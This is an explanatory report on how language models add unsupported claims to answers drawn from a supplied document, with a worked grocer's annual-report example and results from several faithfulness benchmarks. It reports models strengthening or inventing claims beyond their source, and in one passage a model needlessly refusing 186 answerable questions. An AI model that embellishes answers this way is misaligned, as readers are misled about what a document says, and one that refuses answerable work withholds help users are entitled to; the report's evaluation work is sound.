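# Unsupported extrapolation and hedged speculation in answers drawn from long documents, and how to grade them

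## What it means for an answer to stay within its document

People often give a language model a document, such as a contract, a clinical guideline or a company's annual report, and ask it for a figure, a comparison or a summary. They usually tell the model to answer only from that document, which this report calls the source document. A claim is one statement in the answer that a reader could check on its own, so a long sentence may contain several. An answer is faithful if the source document supports every claim in it.

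*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for this situation. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." In one, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and how they might affect the people who do the job now. The answer has to leave out any information about window cleaning that comes from outside the document, even where that information conflicts with the document.

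That last condition separates two properties that are both commonly called "accuracy". Faithfulness is agreement with the source document, and factuality is agreement with the world. An answer can have one without the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the passage, though no such man ever lived there. The reply that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address is true, but the passage doesn't support it. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify in advance which facts answers are checked against and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Answers drawn from a document are checked against that document, which takes precedence over other sources.

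If an annual report misprints the year's revenue, a faithful answer repeats the misprint. People who test faithfulness generally accept this consequence. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote reference material on subjects such as UK immigration rules, gave it to two models, and graded their answers against it without checking whether the rules were still current.

Models' scores also suggest that staying within a document and knowing things are different skills. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on document-based requests and on trivia answered from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the documents and 30.6% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The tests use different questions, so a model's two percentages can't be compared directly, but the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests.

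Checking whether an answer is true is a poor way to find out whether it had any basis in the document. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested models that could request more evidence before answering, using 64 cases in which the visible information left the answer open. Each visible prompt had two hidden completions, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. Twenty-one cases ended in an unsupported answer. Eleven of those answers happened to be right, so a grader with only the answer key would have passed them. The near-even split comes from the design, so it doesn't show how often guesses are right in practice.

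### When a document supports a claim

"Supported" needs a definition that two people could apply to the same sentence and mostly agree. Language researchers already had one from a task called recognizing textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini described the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) as deciding whether a reader can infer a given hypothesis from a given text. The wording that became standard, which appears in the guidelines of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC, 2011), relies on ordinary reading rather than formal logic: a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

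"Most likely" allows some inferences that fall short of proof. One text from 2005 mentions an airport shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could have been wounded and died months later, but the annotators marked the hypothesis as entailed. However, they required that a reader be able to infer every part of a hypothesis.

Readers also bring their own knowledge, and the definition has to specify how much of it counts. Under TAC's rule, the text and background knowledge together may entail a hypothesis, but background knowledge alone may not. If a text reports an aircraft's second flight, a reader may conclude that there was a first. A text reporting that a trial "is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that the defendant went to court that day, even if the annotator has read elsewhere that he did.

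A claim can fail this test because the document contradicts it or because the document leaves its truth unknown. The main task in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) required systems to distinguish these cases, using the verdicts entailment, contradiction and unknown. One text describes British Airways, then in merger talks with Iberia, as Europe's third-largest airline, which contradicts the claim that Iberia is the third-largest. Another reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp. Whether it killed four boy scouts is unknown, because the dead may have been adults. Graders of document-based answers have adopted this scheme. For example, one of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested sorts sentences into supported, contradictory and unsupported, with a fourth label for greetings and other sentences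 that need no evidence.

Three annotators judged each pair in the 2008 challenge, and they did not always agree on the label. When they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed extra information that made the hypothesis more specific than the text. In other cases they could not agree whether the text contradicted the hypothesis or left it open. The organisers discarded those pairs, but someone grading real answers has to decide such cases.

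The other widely used definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence is supported if an ordinary listener would agree with it after "According to" and the name of the source are put in front. The grader first has to work out what the sentence means in context. In the paper's example, a system answers "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. The grader takes this to mean that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and tests that fuller sentence. If the grader cannot work out the meaning, the sentence fails without being checked against the source.

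In the Harrison case, the source gives a birth date of 25 February 1943 and a release date of November 1968. The number 25 appears only as a day of the month, but a reader can work out by subtraction that Harrison was 25 at the release, and Rashkin and colleagues count the sentence as attributable to the source. They describe a harder case in which a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions.

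For most claims, the entailment definition and the "according to" test should give the same result, but the "according to" test depends more on wording. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply it strictly, without assumptions beyond the text, and to fail any output that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. An answer built from accurate pieces of a document can therefore fail if it gives the wrong impression of the whole. The test does not measure factuality, so the grader never has to decide whether the source is right.

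### Contradicting a source and adding to it

An older way of sorting errors, whose terms are still used, comes from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark every unsupported stretch of words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles and label each stretch as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic error adds material that the document does not contain.

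One of the articles covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic. Another summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which is extrinsic because the article never mentions the year. The year is correct, but including it still makes the summary fail the "according to the article" test.

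Correct additions like that one were rare at the time. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false. Their systems were far weaker than today's, so the figure is now of historical interest. They were willing to accept additions from background knowledge if these were true and improved the summary, but they noted that the field had reached no consensus on this.

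Later writers simplified the pair. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe as standard, intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic errors cannot be verified from it. This definition of intrinsic errors leaves out misuses of the text that do not contradict it. The article on Goldsmith, for example, gives no reason to think that Khan had once been mayor but does not deny it, so a grader looking only for contradictions would miss the error. The simpler split is still in use. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts contradictions and unsupported additions as its two forms of unfaithfulness. It does not count omissions or refusals, since an answer that leaves something out may be unhelpful but has not invented anything.

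All of these errors are called "hallucinations". Liu and colleagues describe how the word first referred to translations unrelated to the original, then to summaries with unsupported content, and now commonly to any fluent falsehood. Under that last meaning, the correct "2016" would not be a hallucination. "Unsupported addition" is a safer term because it covers any claim in an answer that the source document does not support, whether true or false.

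### A grocer's annual report

Suppose a grocery company publishes its annual report for 2025. According to the report, the company opened 12 stores during the year, all of them in Ohio, and its revenue rose from $500 million to $540 million. The report adds that the distribution centre "may reach capacity in 2027". It states no plans for new stores. Someone gives the report to a language model, asks how the company grew in 2025 and what comes next, and tells the model to use only the report. The answer has six sentences:

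1. The company opened 12 stores in Ohio in 2025.
2. Its revenue rose by $40 million.
3. Its distribution centre will reach capacity in 2027.
4. If demand holds, the company may expand into Indiana.
5. Ohio has more than 11 million residents.
6. The report sets out no plans for new stores after 2025.

The sentence about the 12 stores is a restatement of the report in slightly different words. The $40 million is a derivation, because it appears nowhere in the report but a reader can get it by subtracting 500 from 540, much as one gets Harrison's age. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a passage, counts an answer as grounded if a reader can derive it from the passage alone, which includes steps like this subtraction.

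The answer about the distribution centre uses "will" where the report uses "may". This is strengthening, which means restating the document with more certainty or wider scope than it has. It is easy to miss because the rest of the sentence matches the report. A widening of scope can be just as hard to notice. One model that Mohammadi tested had material saying that most university programmes require an English score of 6.5, and it answered that the score needed is 6.5.

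The report does not mention Indiana. The sentence about it is an extrapolation, an unsupported addition that extends a document's content to a time, place or case the document does not cover. It also has two hedges, "if demand holds" and "may", which lower the answer's commitment to the claim. An extrapolation with a hedge is called hedged speculation. The report itself uses "may" about the distribution centre, to express the company's own caution, and that "may" looks the same as the one the model added to the sentence about Indiana.

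Ohio's population is an outside fact, meaning one that is true but does not appear in the source document. The final sentence is a statement of absence, a claim that the report leaves something out. No single passage can support it, so someone has to read the whole report to check it. The sentence is also a form of withholding, which means telling the reader that the document does not answer part of the question instead of filling the gap.

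Graders disagree about every sentence here except the first, partly because their instructions differ. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts its judge, a model that decides whether claims are supported, to reject anything the document does not directly support or trivially entail. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) accepts reasonable inferences and leaves most statements that something is absent unchecked.

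Real answers contain other kinds of addition too. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, looked at unsupported passages that human annotators had marked and an automated detector had missed. Many turned out to be labelling mistakes. They used a language model to sort the rest into overgeneralization, unsupported detail, misattribution and subjective language, so the proportions are rough. Overgeneralization, which is closely related to strengthening, was the largest group. The grocer's answer contains no misattribution and no subjective language (a phrase like "an impressive year" would be an example).

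A reader who has not opened the annual report sees six sentences in the same tone and cannot tell which came from it. Mohammadi thinks an answer that gets the covered parts right and adds something without saying so is worse for the reader than one that fills a gap with a plausible figure. That seems right, since the correct sentences make the others more believable. A supplier might plan around a full warehouse in 2027, or a landlord in Indianapolis might hold a site open, though the company has announced neither.

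## When models go beyond the document, and how often

How often a model goes beyond the document depends heavily on how the user tells the model to use it. Mohammadi measured this by giving two models the same questions and texts, with and without a short instruction.

Each of Mohammadi's 30 cases has a three-part question and a text that covers one, two or all three parts. The cases come from five scenarios, each with six versions of the text, and contain 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. He wrote the incomplete texts to tempt a model into guessing. In one scenario, the user asks whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the same goes for their family. One version of the text establishes that the user pays the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but leaves out what the payment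 buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family, which the text doesn't support.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered every case five times. Mohammadi repeated the questions because earlier runs had been unstable even with temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. In one case, nine of ten runs agreed on his first try, but six days later all three runs gave the opposite answer.

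The default prompt introduced the text only as reference material. In the second condition, Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from that material and to say when it did not cover part of the question.

| Share of parts | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
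| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

By default, both models filled most gaps from their own knowledge, but the instruction almost stopped this. The default rates show what a model does when nobody has told it how to use the text, not that it is unable to hold back. With the instruction, Llama also began withholding answers that the text did contain, but Haiku did not.

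The rate also varied by subject. Without the instruction, Haiku made claims on 40% of the uncovered parts in the scenario on family rights and 97% in the one on automated job applications. Each figure comes from about 40 parts, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

Once the models had the instruction, they rarely added new facts, and most of the remaining failures were claims made stronger than the text supported. One model answered "No" when the text said that "many job sites prohibit bots". Another answer said the user needs explicit consent, although the text gave consent and a contract as two examples of a lawful basis for handling someone's data. Both answers reduced a qualified statement to a yes or a no, which the user seemed to want. The rates of 0.02 and 0.08 for covered parts with the instruction are probably too low, because a stronger judge model put them at 0.17 and 0.19 for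 the same answers.

This small pilot used short texts, all written by one person. Haiku's results with instructions are so close to perfect that the cases can't distinguish between strong models. A rate of zero on a few paragraphs about visas is also weak evidence of how a model will perform on a long annual report.

### Long answers that must be right throughout

The FACTS Grounding benchmark is much larger, and every prompt already includes an instruction to use only the document. Jacovi and colleagues published 860 of its 1,719 prompts and kept 859 private. The documents run to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or roughly 24,000 English words, but most are far shorter. The mean is 2,500 tokens, or about four pages. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The people who wrote the requests had to avoid anything that called for expert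 knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain many of the failures.

An answer passes only if the judge models find that it addresses the request and that every claim that needs support has it. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported scores for 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Grok 4 scored 54.7%, GPT-4.1 45.6% and o3 36.2%, and o4 mini came last with 29.3%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

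Newer models did not always do better than older ones from the same company. Gemini 3 Pro led the wider set of FACTS tests, which also covers memory, web search and images, but scored five points below its predecessor on documents. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. Anyone upgrading to a model that is better in general should therefore test it again on this task.

These scores look much worse than Mohammadi's instructed rates, but much of the difference may come from the unit of scoring. Mohammadi scored each part of a question separately, while FACTS fails a whole answer for one unsupported claim. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 74% of such answers would pass, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. A model can therefore fail a quarter of its answers even when nearly all of its claims are supported. With a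 5% chance per claim, about 36% would pass, which is close to o3's score. These calculations are only illustrations, since real errors cluster, some answers fail for being evasive, and the judges make mistakes.

### Company filings and a working chatbot

FACTS doesn't show what kind of addition made an answer fail, but *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by type. It tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about 43 companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which are much like the grocer's annual report. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company across several years.

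Several of their error labels describe unsupported additions. One covers invented attributes of a company, including policies and strategies it never announced. Others cover invented comparisons between companies and invented trends over time. A separate label, "excessive inference", applies to overgeneralized or speculative conclusions that the facts do not warrant. The sentence about the grocer expanding into Indiana could plausibly get either the label for invented attributes or "excessive inference", depending on how the judge reads "may".

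Models very often invented attributes when comparing companies, with 22,885 cases. For scale, 17 models answering 2,500 comparison questions each produce 42,500 answers. Models invented 4,834 more comparisons in the comparison questions than in the single-passage questions. Invented trends reached 8.43% in the multi-year questions, their highest share in any of the three tasks.

These counts are better evidence of which tasks lead models to invent claims than of how many inventions a reader would find. Three judge models examined each answer, and an error label counted if any one of them gave it, so the totals are at least as high as any single judge's would be. The label for invented attributes also covers claims that contradict the filings, and Jiang and colleagues do not separate those from claims the filings merely fail to support.

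Benchmarks also use questions that researchers or models wrote for the purpose, whereas *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Korean financial chatbot in real use. The chatbot searches a collection of documents and answers from the passages it retrieves. Human assessors read 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as errors of some kind. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224, about 52%, as hallucinations. If that share holds for the other flagged answers, about 21.9% of the 2,265 answers contained a hallucination.

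Of the 224 cases the experts confirmed, 73 were fabricated details, 65 were answers to questions that the retrieved passages could not answer, and nine were subjective opinions. These additions make up about two thirds of the confirmed cases, or roughly 14% of all the chatbot's answers on the same extrapolation. Cho and colleagues' total also includes 45 contradictions, as well as answers that miss the question and needless refusals. The figures come from one service with one set of documents, and another could do much better or worse. But they suggest that unsupported additions are a routine problem in practice and can outnumber contradictions.

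### What prompts the additions

The evidence is strongest for missing instructions as a cause, because Mohammadi changed only the instruction between his two conditions. Adding an instruction takes little effort and is worthwhile for anyone who wants faithful answers, but the FACTS scores show that it does not eliminate unsupported claims. Mohammadi also cites a study by Yohanes Setiawan, who found that telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

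Models also seem to make unsupported claims much more often when the text doesn't cover what they are asked. In Mohammadi's default runs, the models made such claims about most of the parts that the text didn't cover, but only about a quarter of the parts it did. Cho and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 questions from their benchmark. A judge model found 58 cases where a model answered even though the passages lacked the evidence, and 13 where the passages covered the question but the answer added unverifiable material.

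GPT-4o answered without evidence 14 times but refused 186 questions that it could have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only three of those but answered without evidence 44 times. A model may therefore have a low rate of additions only because it refuses too readily, and an evaluation can't detect this unless it counts needless refusals.

#### Questions that assume an answer

The question about "what comes next" for the grocer presupposes that the annual report covers it, whereas "Does the report set out any plans?" does not. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with questions that presuppose an answer in the documents. Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it. Some of the questions ask about people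 or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others ask for a detail that a particular document omits. Because Roig knows everything the documents contain, a program can score the answers without a judge model.

Models that were good at finding facts did not always avoid inventing them. In tests with about 32,000 tokens of documents on one type of hardware, GLM 4.5 was 97% accurate overall and invented answers to fewer than 2% of these trick questions. Qwen3 235B was 89% accurate overall but invented answers to 23% of them. A user who tests a model only with questions that the document answers would see little sign of this difference.

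All these trick questions assume that their subject exists, so Roig's results don't show how much neutral wording would help. It would probably help somewhat, and rewording a question takes little effort. Format requirements may create the same pressure. One FACTS prompt, about which famous economists a document mentions, requires exactly three bullet points in each section. If the document contains only one point about an economist, the model still has to fill two more bullets.

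#### Document length

Roig also varied the amount of text, going well beyond the 32,000 tokens at which FACTS stops. At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trick questions, and models in the top group typically did so for 5% to 7%. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, or around 150,000 words, every model invented answers to more than 10% of the trick questions.

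Part of that pattern could come from the choice of models, because all 35 took the shortest test but only 26 could handle 128,000 tokens and only 11 could handle 200,000. Following a single model across lengths avoids this problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier and smaller study using the same method, found that GLM-4.6 invented 10.2% of such answers at 32,000 tokens and 78.6% at 200,000. Most models in that study got worse with length. Qwen3-Next-80B was an exception, falling from 40.9% on the shortest test to 9.6% at 128,000 tokens and then rising to 15.2%. The 40.9% figure may be unreliable because the shortest test contained few trick questions.

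Fin-RATE's results are more mixed. Its single-passage questions come with about 800 words of text on average, its multi-year questions with about 36,000 and its company comparisons with about 44,000. The best accuracy dropped from 57% on the single-passage questions to 43% or 44% on the other two types, even when the models received the right passages. But those two types are also harder for a reason besides length, since they require a model to compare several filings. And among the closed-source models, which were the strongest group, hallucination errors were less common on the company comparisons than on the single-passage questions, while self-contradictions were more common.

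So models probably do invent more when documents are longer, at least when a question asks for something that isn't there. The size of the effect on a real annual report is much less certain, because Roig's documents came from templates, and searching many similar records for a missing name is a different task from reading a single continuous report.

#### Training

Researchers often suggest that training pushes models towards answers that look complete. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a model first learns by predicting the next token in ordinary text, which encourages plausible writing whether or not a supplied document supports it. Later training can make the model more accurate, but developers also train for qualities such as creativity, which can conflict with accuracy. The argument is reasonable, but Jacovi and colleagues did not test it.

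The evidence is indirect. Roig found that a model's family predicted its resistance to invention better than its size did. Models in a family usually share much of their training, so this fits the idea that training matters. Jiang and colleagues found that models tuned for finance hallucinated more consistently than the other groups. Their share of correct answers fell from 24% on single passages to about 1% on company comparisons. The researchers attribute this to tuning on single documents, which they think teaches a model to fill in missing numbers and relationships from familiar financial patterns. In the grocer's case, such a model might have seen many reports in which a company that opened 12 stores went on to announce more. However, the finance models also differ from the others in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. A proper test would train two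 otherwise identical models with different rewards for withholding and compare their answers.

Roig found that most models fabricated less at higher temperatures, so the results give little support to setting the temperature to zero to reduce fabrication, as operators sometimes do. Zero did give the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. The choice of model made far more difference than the temperature.

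### How many additions are hedged

The rates above combine unhedged inventions with cautious guesses. Mohammadi counts "it usually depends on X" as a claim even after "I don't know", and doesn't report such claims separately. Fin-RATE's label for excessive inference likewise covers speculative conclusions with or without a "may", and Cho and colleagues' categories don't mention hedges. So we can't tell from these studies what share of unsupported additions would look like the sentence about Indiana.

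*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) counted hedged errors in computer programming. It tested 17 models with requests for code that is impossible in theory and requests that named plausible things that don't exist. The two oldest models hedged 4% of their hallucinations, while the three that hallucinated least hedged 29%. Across all 17, the hedged share tended to rise as the hallucination rate fell, but the correlation was moderate (−0.46) and could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

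A hedge in that study often means that the model pointed out a problem and then wrote the code anyway, which isn't quite the same as writing that a company "may" expand. But if document-based answers follow a similar pattern, better models would make fewer unsupported additions and hedge a larger share of the ones they still made. A grader with a rule only for inventions stated as fact would then have no rule for a growing share of unsupported additions.

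## Deciding what the answer is allowed to contain

Before reading an answer, a grader has to decide what the task allowed it to contain. The sentence about the grocer expanding into Indiana is a fault if the user said to use only the annual report, but a user who asked what the company might do next wanted a sentence like it.

Liu and colleagues offer a framework for this with three parts: a reference source, which determines what counts as true; a view, which is the part of that source the model was given; and a conflict policy for when sources disagree. Once these are fixed, a grader can mark each claim true, false or unknown. In one of their examples, an article reports that a company's quarterly revenue missed analysts' expectations, but a summary says revenue exceeded them. The article is the reference source, the model was given all of it, and no outside knowledge may override it, so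 the claim is false.

A grader testing whether a document-based answer is faithful has to fail unknown claims as well as false ones. This rule has to be added to the framework because Liu and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if one of its claims is false, and many unsupported additions are unknown rather than false. In another example, a model says the fictional country of Freedonia has a population of two million, and they mark the figure unknown because no retrieved document gives a population. The Indiana sentence and Ohio's population are also unknown when checked against the annual report.

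A claim that is missing from the document may still be true. For example, a company can have plans that it leaves out of its annual report. "The report doesn't support this" is therefore a safer verdict than "this is false".

### The grocer's answer under three instructions

Under "use only the report", the report is the reference source and takes precedence over anything the model remembers. "Use the report and your knowledge" also allows facts from outside the report, so the answer can include Ohio's population if the figure is right. The Indiana sentence still fails unless the model remembers a real announcement, because general knowledge about grocers isn't evidence of this company's plans.

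"What might the company do next?" is a different sort of request because no source can yet settle whether a forecast is right, however sensible it is. The grader has to judge whether the forecast has a basis in the report. The answer should give the forecast as a marked inference, meaning a conclusion that the answer openly presents as its own, with the passages that support it.

| Sentence in the answer | "Use only the report" | "Use the report and your knowledge" | "What might the company do next?" |
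|---|---|---|---|
| It opened 12 stores in Ohio | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Revenue rose by $40 million | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The distribution centre will reach capacity in 2027 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| If demand holds, it may expand into Indiana | Reject | Reject | Accept only as a marked inference |
| Ohio has more than 11 million residents | Reject | Accept if true | Depends on whether the task allows outside facts |
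| The report sets out no plans for new stores | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The user in the running example asked "what comes next" and said to use only the report. They probably want to know what the report says about the future, which is only that the distribution centre may reach capacity in 2027.

Many requests don't mention outside knowledge. The judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) lets the model use its own knowledge unless the task implies that the answer must be based on the supplied text, as a request for a summary does. An answer that clearly contradicts the text counts as unfaithful whatever the task. A question about a particular company's annual report seems to carry the same implication as a request for a summary, so it makes sense to grade the answer as if the user had said "use only the report".

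The table assumes that the model received the whole report, but many systems pass it only a few retrieved passages. The answer "The report sets out no plans for new stores" could then be right about those passages and wrong about the report. Someone comparing models should check each answer against what the model received, while someone testing the whole product should check it against the full report, because readers will assume that the answer describes all of it.

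The conflict policy matters most when the user allows outside knowledge. Suppose the model's training data included a news story that put the grocer's 2025 revenue at $530 million. The instruction doesn't specify which figure to give. Liu and colleagues accept that any policy may be subjective. A reasonable one is to follow the report on the company's own figures and let the answer mention the other figure if it gives the source.

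### The strict position

On the strict view, every unsupported addition is a fault, even a true one. *HalluGuard* (2025), which presents small models for checking claims against documents, counts a claim as grounded only if information stated in the document fully supports it. It treats a claim whose truth depends on outside knowledge as a hallucination. Under a judge prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), an answer likewise fails if it adds information to the supplied text. An answer can be incomplete or include irrelevant material and still pass, as long as the text supports everything in it.

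*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares this standard with a looser one, factual correctness, which an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference text or gets a specific fact wrong, such as a date or a name. An answer that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail fails both standards, but one that adds a true detail, as the sentence about Ohio's population does, fails only the stricter one.

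The choice can change the results greatly. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had seven judge models label the same answers. With a prompt close to the strict standard, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of one model's 300 answers that the person had accepted. With a prompt for factual correctness, it rejected only 40. On the same answers, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so two strong judges applied the first prompt very differently. A grader who wants the strict standard should therefore spell it out.

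The references in that study were short answer keys, which leave almost any elaboration unsupported. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and other document-based answers. Grading such answers on factual correctness would also miss much of what a grader is looking for. For example, "may expand into Indiana" would probably pass, because it contradicts nothing in the annual report and isn't a specific fact like a date.

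### The tolerant position

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, argue that some additions are welcome. They label text that adds nothing unsupported as consistent and divide the rest into three categories:

- **Questionable:** it isn't clear that the text is a hallucination, and people may disagree.
- **Benign:** the text is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
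- **Unwanted:** the text is clearly a hallucination and isn't benign. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that is untrue and that a reader couldn't infer from the passage.

Ohio's population would be benign. The Indiana sentence is harder to place, and "questionable" is probably the best fit.

Bao and colleagues applied these labels to 750 summaries, written by ten models from the same 75 short passages. They chose passages whose summaries automated detectors had disagreed about. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries, with at least two people on each. The annotators marked each suspect stretch of text, labelled it and wrote down their reason. They worked alone at first and then discussed their disagreements, but nobody had to change a label. Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it.

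Averaged over the ten models, about 57% of the summaries were unwanted, 10% questionable, 10% benign and 23% consistent. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues selected difficult cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when only unwanted summaries counted against a model, but came seventh when benign ones counted too. Benign was the worst label given to about 21% of its summaries. Whether a grader tolerates benign summaries could therefore change which model they choose.

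The categories are hard to apply consistently. "Benign" depends on what a reader would welcome, and annotators agreed less once the middle labels were included. The definitions also leave some cases unclear when a passage conflicts with world knowledge. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the passage states that water has a smell and the model answers that water is odourless. The answer contradicts the passage, which suggests "unwanted", but world knowledge supports it, which suggests "benign". A stated policy on which source takes precedence would settle such cases.

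*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies sentences by where their support comes from rather than by whether a reader approves of them. It labels a sentence "Out-Dependent" when the document entails it only in combination with outside knowledge. Annotators had to find a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge. For example, one article mentions a July 2013 explosion at a chemical plant, and a summary calls it the plant's most recent explosion. Two of the three people who labelled that sentence for Bao and colleagues chose "questionable". Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent because the article doesn't establish that no explosion followed.

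Of the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled this way, about 74% were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but another 16% were Out-Dependent or, much more rarely, ambiguous. Its error rate is therefore 6% or about 22%, depending on whether the grader counts those sentences as errors. It makes sense to give outside facts their own label, so that someone who later prefers the other rule can recalculate the score.

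### Do readers want the extra facts?

Bao and colleagues' main argument for tolerance is that users often value what a model adds from its own knowledge and reasoning. They cite earlier research for the view that not all hallucinations are bad, but they didn't test what readers prefer. The claim is still plausible, since someone who doesn't know Ohio may be glad to learn how many people live there.

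Readers can't tell that the population figure came from outside the annual report. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which concerns conflicts between a supplied text and a model's memory, makes a similar objection to earlier methods for resolving them. All but one of those methods return a single answer, so readers can't tell whether it came from the text or from memory. An investor might cite the grocer's annual report for the population figure. That would do little harm, but citing the report for a figure for the company's debt that came from the model's memory could do real damage.

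Asking the model where a claim came from doesn't solve this problem. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, had four models answer simple factual questions and then name their source. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, they replaced the irrelevant document it had been given with one saying that Paris is the capital of France. In the main tests, no model changed its report from "knowledge" to "context". Their reports reflected something about how they had produced the answer, but a grader needs to know whether the document supports it. If the annual report gives the number of new stores, the claim about them passes, even if the model remembered the number.

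Tolerating outside facts also makes grading more work. A strict grader needs only the annual report to reject Ohio's population, but a tolerant one has to look up that figure and every other outside fact. Skipping this check would be risky because models get some facts wrong. On one set of 225 questions, the model tested in *Don't Pick a Winner* answered only 62.7% correctly without any supplied text.

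The better default is to limit an answer drawn from a document to what the document supports. Readers can ask for background if they want it, but they can't easily remove background that the model added after being told to "use only the report." If the task allows outside facts, the answer should still identify them.

### Which inferences the document supports

Even a strict grader has to allow some inference, or it would fail the $40 million figure. In Ding and colleagues' sample, 13% of sentences followed from the document without appearing there explicitly.

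Arithmetic on stated figures is usually safe, but a correct calculation can hide an assumption. Dividing $40 million in growth by 12 new stores gives about $3.3 million, and an answer might report that the new stores brought in an average of that much each. This would be true only if the new stores accounted for all the growth, which the report doesn't say.

An answer may combine two passages if the document establishes how they are connected. One text in Ding and colleagues' sample says that golfers made five holes-in-one in one day, equalling a record from 2002, and that Camilo Villegas made two of them. A summary said that Villegas tied the record with his two. Both facts are in the text, but the record was for the whole day's total, so Ding and colleagues labelled the sentence fabricated. Of the four people who had labelled it for Bao and colleagues, two chose "questionable" and one chose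 "benign".

Common knowledge is harder, because it can either explain what the document means or make up the whole claim. The same golf article says that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary of it says that he won the Masters six times. Only a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket can see that the text supports this. Ding and colleagues label the sentence Out-Dependent, and their definition would give the same label to Ohio's population, which comes entirely from outside the document. Under the Text Analysis Conference's rule on background knowledge, only the Masters sentence passes. How much background to allow should depend on the document's usual readers. An analyst reading a company filing, for instance, knows accounting terms that other people would have to look up.

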